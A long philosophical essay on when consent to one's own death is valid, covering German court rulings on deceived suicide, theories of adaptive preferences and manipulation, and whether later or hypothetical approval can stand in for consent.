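German scholars disagree about when a person who takes his own life is responsible for the decision. According to Erkens, most apply the standards of valid consent. They imagine that someone else had killed the person and ask whether his consent would have been free of defects, setting aside the rule that nobody can legally consent to being killed. Many conclude that a decisive lie is a defect even if the victim knew he would die, but some count only errors about the value the law protects, in this case life.

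A minority, including Koch and Erkens, ask instead whether the law would have excused the person if he had been in the same condition and harmed someone else. It would if he was a child, was seriously disturbed or faced a danger to his life, body or freedom. It would also clear him of intentional killing if he didn't realise what he was doing. On this test the man from Sirius is guilty and the wife is not, because the law doesn't excuse a killer for having believed a false promise.

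The minority view gets much of its support from a comparison with cases in which the deceived person harms someone else. If someone persuades a follower to kill a political opponent by promising him paradise, everyone agrees that the follower is the murderer and that the persuader incited him. Hefendehl (2023), in *Täterschaftliche Tatbegehung (Teil 3)*, gives a similar case, in which one man gets another to beat up a third by telling him that the third is sleeping with his wife. Scholars largely agree that the man who strikes the blows is in control there too, because he knows everything legally relevant about the offence. Erkens asks why the same sort of lie should give the deceiver more control when the victim harms himself.

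Bernd Schünemann, another criminal lawyer, answered that a person who is deceived into wanting to kill someone else can still be held back by the law, which forbids killing other people whatever one's reasons. Suicide has no similar barrier, so whoever supplies the motive controls the result. Erkens replies that the fear of death is at least as strong a barrier as the fear of prison, since a killer might escape punishment, while the husband could be certain that he would die in pain.

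Erkens is probably right about the barriers, but the comparison does not settle the moral question. Courts ask about excuses to decide whether to blame someone for harming another person. The question about the husband is whether he released his wife from her duty not to bring about his death, not whether he is to blame. The murdered political opponent in Erkens's example released no one from such a duty. In support of the majority, Lorenz (2019) similarly argues in *Criminal Liability of Third Parties with Regard to Free-Responsible Suicide* that someone who takes his own life damages himself and also accepts the damage, whereas the rules on excuse were written for people who damage others.

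The comparison also obscures a difference in punishment. The man who promises an assassin paradise still goes to prison for incitement, and German law allows the same sentence for inciting a crime as for committing it. The wife would go unpunished if we treated her lie as only a lie about motive.

Erkens has a better argument, about which lies should count. If a lie about a suicide pact is enough for murder, is it also enough to lie to someone that his football team has been relegated, that the world economy is collapsing, or that his life insurance will pay out? People rarely kill themselves for one reason, and the husband's reasons are unclear. He knew about the affair, so it is puzzling that he believed his wife would die with him. He may already have been thinking of suicide and needed only a little encouragement. Erkens thinks a court can't convict someone of murder by guessing what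 would have happened without the lie.

That is a serious objection to a legal rule, but a weaker one to a moral view. We can be unsure whether a lie was decisive while being sure that, if it was, the liar had no permission. Bromwich and Millum's test has this form. The minority's line is also less sharp than they hope. Erkens accepts that someone is guilty of killing if he falsely tells a man that he has given him an agonising poison, and the man kills himself to escape the pain. The victim's situation resembles that of a person acting under duress. But Koch's doctor also told a man that he would soon die in agony. The main difference is that the patient had weeks to think or to see another doctor, and it is not obvious that this should decide between guilt of killing and no legal liability at all.

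Both Koch and Erkens want to close the gap with a new offence. Erkens points to Swiss law, under which anyone who leads another person to suicide for selfish reasons faces up to five years in prison. As Erkens says, conduct that the law does not punish may still deserve punishment. So even scholars who would acquit the wife need not think that her husband gave her permission.

### What the Federal Court of Justice has said

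In the case of the feigned pact, the lower court in Braunschweig convicted the wife of murder because she had deceived her husband about wanting to die herself. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the conviction in 1985 but expressly left open whether such a deception would be enough by itself. It relied on the rest of her conduct. She wanted to keep firm control of events, chose an evening when he was dejected, pushed the plan through within a few hours, and gave him no chance to think it over calmly. She also arranged all the essentials of what followed.

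Erkens objects that this makes the next case impossible to predict, since it is unclear how many of these facts could be absent before the court would have to acquit. But all of these facts are ways in which the wife, rather than her husband, determined what he decided. Like Bromwich and Millum, the court looked for control, and it was reluctant to find it in a lie alone.

The court addressed the issue further in October 2023 in BGH (2023), the case of a man who had lived for years off a wealthy partner some thirty years older. When the money was nearly gone, the man isolated his partner, by then 77 and severely depressed, and repeatedly humiliated and beat him. One night he spent more than eight hours on the telephone urging his partner to kill himself. The partner attempted suicide and survived, and the court upheld the man's conviction for attempted manslaughter.

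The court set out conditions for a free decision to die that largely match those in its 2025 ruling on assisted suicide. Two of them concern false beliefs. First, the person must actually know all the points that matter to the decision. Second, deception can make the decision unfree if it is apt to prevent, or substantially impair, a reflective choice in keeping with the person's own idea of himself. Neither condition distinguishes lies about the act from lies about the reasons for it. Read literally, the first condition covers the false diagnosis, since a man who wrongly thinks he is dying of cancer does not know the points that matter most.

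A conviction requires both that the victim's decision was unfree and that the deceiver steered what happened. The BGH said that no rigid rule decides whether the deceiver did so. Judges must weigh how serious the victim's lack of knowledge or will was and how strongly the deceiver influenced him. It does not matter whether the deceiver created the weakness or only recognised and used it. The court described the dispute between the two groups of scholars and remarked that the excuse-based view, though supposedly clear, does not always give a coherent answer. It declined to choose between the two views because this defendant would have been convicted under either.

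The court's remarks about deception were general, since the case was decided on cruelty and depression. In its ruling of August 2025, the BGH applied the same test to an actual lie. A retired doctor was helping a severely depressed woman to die. She had survived one attempt and was afraid that another would fail and leave her injured. He promised that this time he would give her something more, if necessary, to make sure she died, but he didn't intend to do so. She knew exactly what she was about to do, and she died within minutes without needing the promised help. The court still counted the promise against the freedom of her decision, because the promise had removed a fear that was holding her back.

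So a lie can count in German law even when the victim understands that the act will kill her. But the court also relied on the woman's illness and on the fact that she had repeatedly changed her mind, sometimes within minutes. It has still not said how it would rule if a single lie were decisive and the victim were a healthy, determined adult.

### The promise of an afterlife

The Sirius case and the feigned pact are more alike than their classification suggests. The woman expected to live on in a new body, and the husband apparently expected to live on with his wife. If both were wrong about what would happen to them after death, it is not obvious why only her mistake counts as an error about the act.

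Suppose the man from Sirius had told the woman one of three stories. She would wake up in a hotel on Lake Geneva, she would wake up on Sirius and never return, or her soul would go to heaven. Erkens would separate the first story from the third on the ground that the homicide laws protect earthly life. Someone who wants to leave this world because of what he expects in the next knows that he has to end his earthly life, just as someone who expects nothing afterwards does. The expectation of heaven is therefore a motive for dying, and the expectation of life on Sirius would presumably be one too.

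The court's result depends on what "earthly life" means. If it means the life of a particular body, then the actual woman knew that she was giving it up, and her mistake was also one of motive. If it means the person's continued existence, then anyone who dies for a heaven that does not exist is mistaken about the act. To reach the court's result, we need something in between, such as a life on earth among other people. This definition is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the woman did not believe that she was giving up her remaining years on earth. She took out insurance partly because she thought she would need money afterwards. A man who expects heaven knows that he will miss his daughter's wedding but thinks that something better will make up for it, so his mistake is one of motive.

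Another reason to treat heaven as a motive is that many religious people could not validly refuse life-saving treatment if a false belief about the afterlife meant that they did not understand death. Taylor points out that Jehovah's Witnesses and Catholics disagree about whether the Bible prohibits blood transfusions, so at least one group is presumably wrong, yet members of both can decide for themselves. Courts also cannot determine which group is wrong.

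If the man invented the heaven story purely for the insurance money, the view that only errors about the act matter would still make the woman's agreement valid. He could then avoid a murder conviction by telling her that she would go to heaven rather than Lake Geneva. That can't be right, because both stories would give him the same power over her. Bromwich and Millum's account avoids this result without requiring anyone to decide whether heaven exists. Although she understood that she would die, he would have no permission to bring about her death, because he did not believe the story, knew it would settle her decision and told it for that purpose.

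The husband's hope of staying with his wife for ever is a mixed case. She lied that she was coming too, but she does not seem to have given him the belief in a life after death. That part came from his own faith, or perhaps just his way of speaking. On the same account, her lie is enough to undo his consent if he would have refused to go alone, because she knew what he wanted and lied about the one part of it that depended on her.

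A preacher who sincerely believes in the heaven he describes is a harder case. Followers who die at his urging know that they are dying, so they aren't mistaken about the act, and nobody has deceived them about their reasons for it. If their agreement still doesn't give him permission, the explanation must be how they came to want what he offered.

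## The view that the origin of a wish decides whether it can ground consent

Suppose Agnes is 78 and can no longer look after herself. She has always lived in a small religious community, which teaches that people who can no longer work give the others a last gift by dying. Nobody has lied to her. The elders believe what they teach, her doctor has described her illness accurately, and the money spent on her care really would pay for the children's school. When a fellow member offers to help her die, she gladly accepts.

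Her agreement passes the tests for false belief. She knows that she will die, so she isn't mistaken about the act, and she is also right about the facts behind her reasons. The offer has no hidden deal-breaker, and no liar controls her decision. Her belief that her death would be a gift may be false, but it is a judgement about what is worth doing, and, as with beliefs about an afterlife, the validity of consent can't depend on first settling who is right. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, tentatively suggests that a person who picks up a false moral belief from a mistaken book need not lack autonomy.

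### Standing behind one's own wish

Perhaps we should ask whether Agnes endorses her wish. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish that he didn't. According to theories that grew out of this idea, people govern themselves when they act on desires they want to be moved by, so the smoker isn't governing himself when he gives in. Agnes passes this test easily, because she is proud of her wish and would be ashamed to lose it.

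Enoch's main example shows what is wrong with Frankfurt's test. A young woman grows up in a very conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She goes hungry too, and prefers to. Suppose she also identifies with this preference completely, without inner conflict. Frankfurt's test then counts her as fully autonomous, while Enoch thinks her wholeheartedness makes the case more troubling. Her upbringing gave her both the preference and the standards by which she approves of it.

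Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a similar case from Marilyn Friedman. A wife raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to stop having such disobedient desires. Under the test, her wish to be obedient takes priority. Yet her reluctance to wash the dishes seems to be the one part of her that her upbringing didn't shape.

The German Federal Court of Justice's standard requires a reflective choice that fits the person's own idea of themselves. It has the same problem in Agnes's case, because her idea of herself came from the lessons that taught her to welcome death.

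### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers usually discuss these cases as adaptive preferences, which people form because the alternatives are unavailable or punished. Jon Elster coined the term and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Enoch narrows the idea of an adaptive preference. A teenager wants above all to be a great composer, discovers that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy. If she still thinks composing would have been better, her preferences haven't adapted, and she has taken her second choice. Her preference is adaptive only if she now thinks she would choose philosophy even if she had the talent to compose.

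The same distinction matters for consent to die. Suppose a man asks for help to die because his town provides no care at home and he can't bear the thought of living in an institution. He would much rather live at home with help. On Enoch's view, he consents to one option over the others on offer, but not to having only those options. His agreement may give permission to the doctor who helps him, but the town can't cite it to excuse the missing care. Agnes, by contrast, would turn down good care if someone offered it.

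Enoch accepts that adaptive preferences are often irrational in one respect. Our reasons for wanting something normally come from what it is like, but the fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes because wanting them hurts. This is like believing that the number of stars is even because someone will pay you to believe it. Adapting can still be a very good idea, and for people living under oppression it may be a way to survive. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* goes further and argues that many of the preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational.

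A badly reasoned wish can still be a person's own. A man with a week to live may come to see his death as a gift to his family because this makes it easier to bear. His reasoning may be poor, but nobody imposed the view on him.

### Enoch's argument from injustice

John Stuart Mill condemned polygamy among the Mormons but thought the state must leave it alone, because the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill treats the women's consent as decisive without asking what shaped their will. Enoch thinks consent matters because it is valuable for people to shape their own lives. So we should ask whether a particular act of consent has that value.

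"Autonomy" here covers two values, which Enoch had already distinguished in an article on hypothetical consent. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it. She has non-alienation if her own deep commitments determine how it goes. The two usually go together, but if a government imposed a rule on me without asking, and the rule fit my values perfectly, it would violate my sovereignty but not my non-alienation.

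The self-starving woman is in the opposite position. Nobody overrules her choices about eating, so her sovereignty is intact. But according to Enoch, she lacks non-alienation, even though she doesn't feel at odds with herself.

Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it, even if she endorses it. This applies to a woman who wants to starve for a husband who already has enough, and who wants this because her society routinely violates her rights. Enoch doesn't think the content of her wish makes it less autonomous. Another woman might want the same out of love, in a society where nobody expects it of her, and we would have no reason to think that the choice wasn't hers. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still not be fully the person's own.

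Several restrictions keep this criterion from disqualifying nearly every preference. Suppose a kidnapper locks a man for years in a room with a piano and little else, and the man still loves playing after his release. The kidnapping led to his love of the piano, but its injustice is incidental to that love, so Enoch counts the love as his own. Enoch admits he has no full account of which causal routes matter. Autonomy also comes in degrees, and a person loses more of it when the injustice is more serious and did more to shape the preference. She can later make such a preference her own, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway, as long as the endorsement isn't a product of the same injustice.

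Enoch applies this to consent. If the teenager lets you take her instruments because someone lied to her about her musical talent, her permission may lack its full force. This holds even if someone other than you told the lie, although you might then have an excuse. Enoch's account therefore covers more cases than Bromwich and Millum's, which treats consent as defective because of what the person relying on it did to get it.

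Suppose Agnes's community kept girls out of school and punished anyone who asked for help. On Enoch's view, her agreement to die lacks most of the value that makes consent worth respecting, and an outsider who helps her die can't rely on that agreement as he could on an ordinary patient's request.

Enoch calls this conclusion dangerous and qualifies it carefully. If a preference isn't autonomous, there is one less reason to leave the person alone, but that isn't itself a reason to interfere. Other reasons to leave her alone remain, including her sovereignty and the difficulty of knowing what shaped anyone's wishes. But most of these cautions are about stopping people from doing what they want, and the man who has offered to help Agnes die wouldn't be interfering with her by declining. He needs her permission to act, so any doubt about her wish counts against going ahead.

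### Pettigrew's objections

Pettigrew's *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (2024) offers two counterexamples to Enoch's criterion. In one, a gay man in a severely homophobic society prides himself on solving his problems alone. He can't end the street attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose to fight alongside the others even if he could win alone. His preference results from oppression, but it seems wrong to say that he lacks autonomy when he acts on it.

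In the other example, a society believes that men are innately wise. It never corrects boys, but it criticises and punishes girls who are selfish, cruel or violent. It wrongs the girls by treating them as inferior. But they grow up with better values than the boys, and Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their choices are any less autonomous.

Enoch could not easily treat the activist like the kidnapped pianist, because the injustice is hardly incidental when the activist is fighting it. A better reply is that the activist has made the preference his own, since he knows exactly what pushed him into the group and is glad of the result. But then his autonomy depends on how he came to hold the preference and what he understood about it, and Enoch says little about either.

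Pettigrew's other objection is that the criterion may be circular. A society might offer women roles that reward caring for others and men roles that reward pursuing their own interests. Women there grow up fairly altruistic, men fairly self-centred, and both get what they want. Whether this society oppresses women depends partly on whether their preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but according to Enoch, that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter.

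Enoch anticipated some of this and requires that we be able to describe the injustice without mentioning the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. That is easy for the self-starving woman, whose society wrongs her in many other ways. It is much harder if Agnes's community educated her well, cares for her tenderly, and has never punished anyone for wanting to live, but teaches that dying is a gift. Then only the teaching could have wronged her, and whether it did seems to depend on whether it left her able to decide for herself, which is the question we were trying to answer.

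### How the wish was formed

Pettigrew's own proposal, in the American Philosophical Association blog essay *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, is to look at the mechanism by which a preference forms. It starts from the observation that some preferences produced by unjust pressure can ground consent and others can't.

You admire an ornament at a friend's house, and the friend offers it to you. The friend sincerely wants others to have what they like, but only because the friend's family punished any sign of wanting things for oneself. Coming to want what the family demanded was safer than pretending to, because someone who pretends may slip up. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong to take the ornament, though less wrong than taking it without an offer.

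In another case, a patient agrees to surgery that may cure or kill them. Their illness will make work impossible, and everything in their society, from films to school lessons, has taught them that only productive lives have value. Pettigrew again finds the consent less than fully effective.

In another example, Holt never wanted children but has one because of social stigma and a partner's pressure. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Games that had seemed dull and repetitive now seem part of forming a bond, and discipline seems a way to help the child find out who they want to be. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew counts that consent as fully effective, even though unjust pressure led to the change in Holt's views.

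The difference, according to Pettigrew, is that Holt came to value parenthood by attending to it. Pressure forced Holt into contact with a child, but Holt was then free to judge. Threats of punishment leave a person little room to decide what to want. A closed information environment may leave more room, but it withholds what the person would need to decide, such as other ways of thinking.

Agnes resembles the surgery patient, even if her community is kind. She was free to think about the value of a dependent life, but she had only one set of ideas to think with. Pettigrew confines the proposal to preferences formed under unjust pressure, so it only refines Enoch's criterion. But the explanation about room and resources works just as well if nobody acted unjustly. Without the restriction, the proposal would cover the kind community and avoid the circularity.

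The case of Holt is less clear than it looks. A parent can't hand a child back, and someone who can't escape a situation has a strong motive to find it worthwhile. Observers, and perhaps even the parent, may find it hard to tell learning to see the good in a situation from making the best of it. Other people can also steer someone's attention. If an elder took Agnes every week to sit with people dying in pain, and never to visit anyone who lived contentedly with a carer, what she saw would be real but selected.

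People also can't come to value death in Holt's way, by living with it for a while. But Agnes could consider the alternative by spending some months among people who need as much help as she does and don't see themselves as a burden. If she still wanted to die after that, there would be much stronger reason to regard the wish as her own.

These cases also suggest that adaptation is not what matters. Holt's preference is adaptive, since Holt's society punished the alternative, but it seems fine. Agnes's wish in the kind community is worrying even though it is not adaptive, because nobody took her options away or punished her for wanting them. This fits Dorsey's view in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) that something other than adaptation explains what is wrong with the troubling cases. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies with an account of what makes such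 preferences irrational, but that doesn't help much with consent if an irrational wish can still be a person's own. On Dorsey's view, we should ask directly what went wrong for Agnes, which might be her narrow education or simply that death is bad for her.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Colburn argues that influence undermines autonomy when it is covert. On this account, a person is autonomous if she decides for herself what is valuable and lives accordingly. She need not have reflected on her values, as long as she would endorse them if she did. But her reflection must also be independent, and it isn't if her commitments have a covert explanation, meaning one that would no longer explain them if she knew about it.

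Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. If they learn about the adverts, they may still want it or they may disown the craving, but either way the adverts no longer fully explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while knowing that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Colburn doesn't object to a person deliberately training herself to want what she can get, because she is hiding nothing from herself.

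The test is useful for one version of Agnes. Suppose the elders had noticed when she was a child how badly she wanted to be loved, and had praised her warmly whenever she spoke of giving herself up. If she would no longer see death as a gift once she learned this, her wish has a covert explanation. But her community influenced her mostly in the open. She knows that she believes what her elders taught her, and she may add that she was lucky to have such teachers. Colburn offers the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition of independence, so passing the test doesn't prove that her wish is her own. Still, the test doesn't detect open teaching from childhood, which is the most thorough way to shape someone's values.

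The view may also rule out consent that is valid. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. Suppose a woman became a cancer researcher to impress her dead father and would be astonished to learn this. If she agrees to transfer to another laboratory, it would be strange to doubt her consent because of that hidden motive.

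### Manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake

The elders' intentions may matter more. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines consent, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reports much less agreement about what manipulation is. Most theories describe it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery or as pressure. One well-known version defines it as hidden influence, which fits subliminal adverts but not guilt trips or nagging, because the victim will almost certainly notice them.

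Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, argues that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes. A trick makes someone believe, feel or attend to the wrong thing. Pressure makes someone act against her better judgement, as when a daughter gives in to her sulking father although she thinks she shouldn't. Noggle holds that because making a mistake is bad, manipulation is always presumptively wrong, though extreme situations can justify it.

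This account doesn't require a false statement of fact, so it can cover planted values. Suppose Agnes's nephew will inherit her house. He thinks the teaching about death is nonsense, but he repeats it to her every Sunday, hoping she will act on it. He is trying to get her to make what he regards as a terrible mistake, and he would be manipulating her even if every fact he mentioned were true. He is much like the man who invents a heaven to collect the insurance.

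A sincere elder is harder to fault. Under the earlier version of the theory in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), what counts as a mistake depends on the influencer's own standards. The elder wants Agnes to see what he takes to be the truth, so he doesn't manipulate her, even if he uses the nephew's exact words. If only manipulation undid consent, Agnes's agreement would give permission to the elder but not to the nephew, although she would have the same wish and die in both cases. Noggle's account seems right about how badly each of them behaves. But to find out whether the wish is hers, we have to look at what the teaching did to her, as Enoch and Pettigrew do.

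### The objection that all values come from outside

Agnes might reply that everyone got their values from somewhere. Her doctor learned to fight death at medical school, and the neighbours who pity her learned from their parents that every life is precious. If her upbringing invalidates her consent, their training and upbringing should invalidate theirs too.

Outside influence alone is not enough to spoil consent under any of these theories. Enoch accepts that no one creates their preferences from nothing, Pettigrew says that outside influence helped form nearly all of them, and Colburn thinks that only opponents of autonomy would define independence as freedom from all influence. All three try to distinguish some influences from others. Enoch also grants that, on a demanding theory of justice, many of our preferences are less than fully autonomous, and regards this as sad but not implausible.

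The fact that some influence is inevitable doesn't excuse every use of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a packed underground train to a job interview. The passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, and Jones takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. The crowding doesn't excuse him, just as the nephew can't excuse his Sundays by saying that someone was bound to influence his aunt. But this answer works best against people who set out to exploit others, and the elders are not doing that.

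A stronger form of the objection compares Agnes with people we think were brought up well. Most parents teach their children that cruelty is wrong without giving the other side a fair hearing. The children learn in something like a closed information environment, with punishments, yet nobody concludes that their kindness isn't their own. Penalising an AI system for changing what its users value raises the same difficulty, because good teachers also change what their students value.

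Part of the answer is that a kind person's neighbours don't need her permission to receive her kindness. We have to examine where a wish came from when someone else intends to rely on it as permission for an act that would otherwise wrong the person who has it. How closely we should look depends on the harm, as Feinberg said about voluntariness in general. If Agnes lends her piano to the school because she learned as a child to share, the school doesn't need to examine where her wish to lend it came from.

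Agnes's decision to die is different, partly because she can't revise it later. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time and unobjectionable from another, because experience can transform people. Holt has such a later standpoint, but Agnes will have none if she dies. So a man who means to help her should first find out whether she has met people who think differently, whether she knows who gains from her death, and whether anyone would treat her worse if she changed her mind. If she has seen other ways of living with her illness, can refuse without losing her place in the community, and still wants to die, the fact that her elders gave her the idea no longer counts against her consent.

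## Whether approval given earlier, later or hypothetically can stand in for consent

Suppose that on the morning she is due to die, Agnes says she isn't sure any more. The man who offered to help might argue that he doesn't need her consent today because she agreed last month, before she got frightened. He might also argue that she would agree now if she were thinking clearly, or that people often feel grateful afterwards to someone who pushed them through a frightening experience. Each argument replaces the consent he lacks with past, future or hypothetical approval.

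Agnes's future gratitude is his weakest argument, because she won't be alive to feel it. But most harms leave the person alive to judge them, and people justify many things by saying "you'll thank me later".

### Approval given afterwards

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin asked what entitles parents to restrict their children for the children's own good. Children can't yet make fully rational decisions, but Dworkin thought parents should restrict them only in ways the children will eventually recognize as right. A parent who makes a child go to the dentist is betting on the child's later agreement, which Dworkin called future-oriented consent.

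Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, turned the remark into a theory that also covers adults. On this theory, a person can give up the right not to be interfered with either before or after the interference. She need not say so afterwards, as long as she would consent if asked or told some relevant fact. But Carter requires that the interference not itself produce the approval, so someone who brainwashes a person, distorts her desires or beliefs, or hides relevant information from her can't then cite her approval.

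Without Carter's restriction, a sufficiently persuasive person could justify doing anything to anyone. But the restriction is hard to state precisely, because in one sense an interference causes every later opinion about it. *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?* (Sun, 2025) describes a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is good at predicting what patients will like, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient loves his new nose. The operation caused his approval, but only by giving him a nose he likes. Carter's restriction makes more sense if it allows approval like his and excludes approval produced by changing how a person judges.

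Some interferences help to form the values by which a person later approves of them. Howard's *Transforming Others* (2015) retells a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who explained on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. The injury helped to give him a career as a clown, and that career presumably helped to form the values by which he now approves of the injury.

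Van De Veer (1979) raises a more basic objection to Carter's theory in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. If I have a right until I give it up, it is unclear how giving it up on Friday can affect what you were permitted to do on Monday. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that it is not strange for a later event to matter to an earlier decision. For example, a bank lends money today because the borrower will repay it later.

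Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad he did it and still demand that he pay for your ruined things. For Chwang, consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and a person can consent afterwards. When a graduate student cited a draft of Chwang's article in a dissertation and only then asked permission, Chwang had no desire for the student to cite it but didn't mind, and said so.

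Later approval has real effects, but it seems closer to forgiveness than to permission. Chwang considers calling it forgiveness, and we normally forgive people for things they had no right to do. Sun imagines that the nose patient wakes up angry, stays angry for a few years and then stops minding. Chwang's view would imply that the surgeon did nothing wrong, which is hard to believe. It is more natural to say that the surgeon wronged the patient and that the patient has let the matter drop.

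Even if Chwang is right, later consent can't justify bringing about a death. Critics pointed out that a person might be struck by lightning before giving the expected consent. Chwang answers that we can judge people by what they reasonably expected when they acted. But someone who helps Agnes to die can't reasonably expect her to consent later, because she will be dead.

### Why being glad doesn't show that the act was right

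If people are usually glad afterward that something was done to them, their approval might still be good evidence that it benefited them. That benefit could help to justify the act even without their consent.

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines this kind of inference in decisions people make for themselves. It often works well, as when Harman is deciding whether to see a film or work on a paper, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. It plainly fails if the gladness will be unreasonable. A drug might cause you to make terrible choices and be delighted with them, but knowing this gives you no reason to take it. The inference also fails if misleading evidence will convince you that a wasted expedition was a triumph.

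Harman is more interested in cases where the later gladness is perfectly reasonable. A fourteen-year-old knows that if she has a baby now, she will love him and be glad that he exists. It doesn't follow that she should have a baby now, because her reasonable attachment to this particular child won't show that fourteen was the best age to become a parent. In Harman's best-known and more controversial example, parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to love the deaf adult he becomes and to be glad of their choice. Harman thinks they have reasoned badly, partly because she believes it is worse to be deaf. Howard doesn't share that belief but agrees that the reasoning is bad.

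The inference relies on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position to judge then, you should have that preference now. It sounds plausible because the matching principle for beliefs does. If I know that tomorrow I will have good reason to expect rain, I should probably expect rain now. But preferences also depend on what we have become attached to, and we become attached to our lives even when they could have gone better.

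Harman also points out that the girl will probably be glad whichever choice she makes. If she waits, she will be glad that she finished school, and she may later have a different child whom she loves just as much. The same reasoning then supports both having a baby now and waiting.

Howard's remedy is to compare all the relevant futures. The clown's father considered only the future in which he broke his son's legs. He should also have considered how his son would feel if he didn't break them. As a grown man with healthy legs, the son would very likely be glad that nobody had broken them.

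### What approval is worth as evidence

Simple arithmetic shows how much evidence that an outcome is good is lost when influence produces the approval. Suppose there are 200 outcomes, 100 good for the people affected and 100 bad, where "good" and "bad" don't just mean that people approve or disapprove. Suppose also that people who haven't been influenced approve of 90% of the good outcomes and 20% of the bad ones. They then approve of 110 outcomes, 90 of which are good. Learning only that such a person approves of an outcome therefore raises the chance that it is good from 50% to about 82% (90 out of 110).

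Now suppose that someone influences these people so effectively that they approve of 95% of the outcomes, whether good or bad. They approve of 95 good outcomes and 95 bad ones, so an approved outcome has a 50% chance of being good, the same as before you knew they approved.

Overall approval has meanwhile risen from 55% to 95%. Approval is informative only insofar as people approve of good outcomes more often than bad ones, and influence can close that gap while making everyone happier. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would therefore wrongly conclude that things had greatly improved. Even partly closing the gap makes approval less informative. If influenced people approved of 95% of good outcomes and 80% of bad ones, their approval would raise the chance that an outcome is good only from 50% to about 54%.

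Harman's teenager is in a similar position, though nobody has manipulated her. She would be glad of either choice, so she can't use her gladness to judge which is better.

The example also shows why waiting isn't enough. Time helps if it lets people see the results or forget a salesman's charm, but not if they still hold the belief that won their approval. A woman whose doctor falsely persuaded her that she had cancer will stay grateful for an unnecessary operation until someone tells her the truth. Delayed ratings in AI training have the same weakness. Carter's reference to "a relevant piece of information" is therefore useful, because the patient's opinion would count for much more once she had learned what the operation achieved and how the doctor obtained her agreement.

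### What the person would have said

Often nobody can ask the person. For example, an unconscious woman may arrive at a hospital needing a blood transfusion to survive. She hasn't consented, but most people think the doctors may go ahead, and a natural explanation is that she would have agreed. Hypothetical consent is agreement that a person hasn't given but would give under stated conditions.

There are two standard objections to relying on hypothetical consent. One is that consent is something a person does, and the patient hasn't done it, even if she would have in other circumstances. The other is that hypothetical consent is superfluous. The patient would agree to the transfusion because she wants to live and has people she loves. If those facts explain why she would agree, and her agreement is supposed to explain why the transfusion is permissible, we may as well say that those facts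 make it permissible directly.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, answers the second objection by analogy with chemistry. Several physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. Its solubility may be enough to explain some biological process, because any of those structures would have worked equally well. Similarly, the patient might have accepted the transfusion because she loves life, because she obeys doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whichever of these is her reason, the fact that she would have accepted matters, even though a further reason explains it.

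Enoch also compares her with a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist who is firmly committed to refusing blood. Neither woman has said anything to the doctors, and we can suppose that survival would be equally good for both. Enoch isn't certain that the doctors may treat the first and not the second, but is sure that the two cases differ morally. The natural way to describe the difference is that the first woman would have agreed to treatment and the second would have refused.

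Enoch largely accepts the objection that a person who would have consented hasn't actually done anything. Hypothetical consent can show that a treatment fits her own deep commitments, a value Enoch calls non-alienation. But it can't give her the final say, because she hasn't made a decision. It is therefore a fair substitute for actual consent only when nobody can ask her.

Whether hypothetical approval can stand in for consent depends heavily on which version of the person we imagine. In the hospital, we imagine the same woman awake. In another of Enoch's examples, you are about to step onto a bridge that you don't know is unstable, and I hold you back because we share no language and I can't warn you in time. Here I imagine you knowing about the danger. Defenders of the state's authority often go further and imagine rational citizens.

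Imagining someone awake changes very little about her, and imagining her informed changes some of her beliefs but not what she cares about. Imagining her rational may change almost anything, depending on what whoever is imagining her thinks is rational. Enoch suggests that this last kind of hypothetical consent is more open to the charge that it is superfluous, since asking what a rational person would accept may just mean asking what there is good reason to do. Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, objects more broadly to attempts to justify overriding people's voluntary choices by appeal to their consent. Pope argues that even the few attempts that work depend in the end on the claim that the interference does people good, and that it would be more honest to defend it on that basis.

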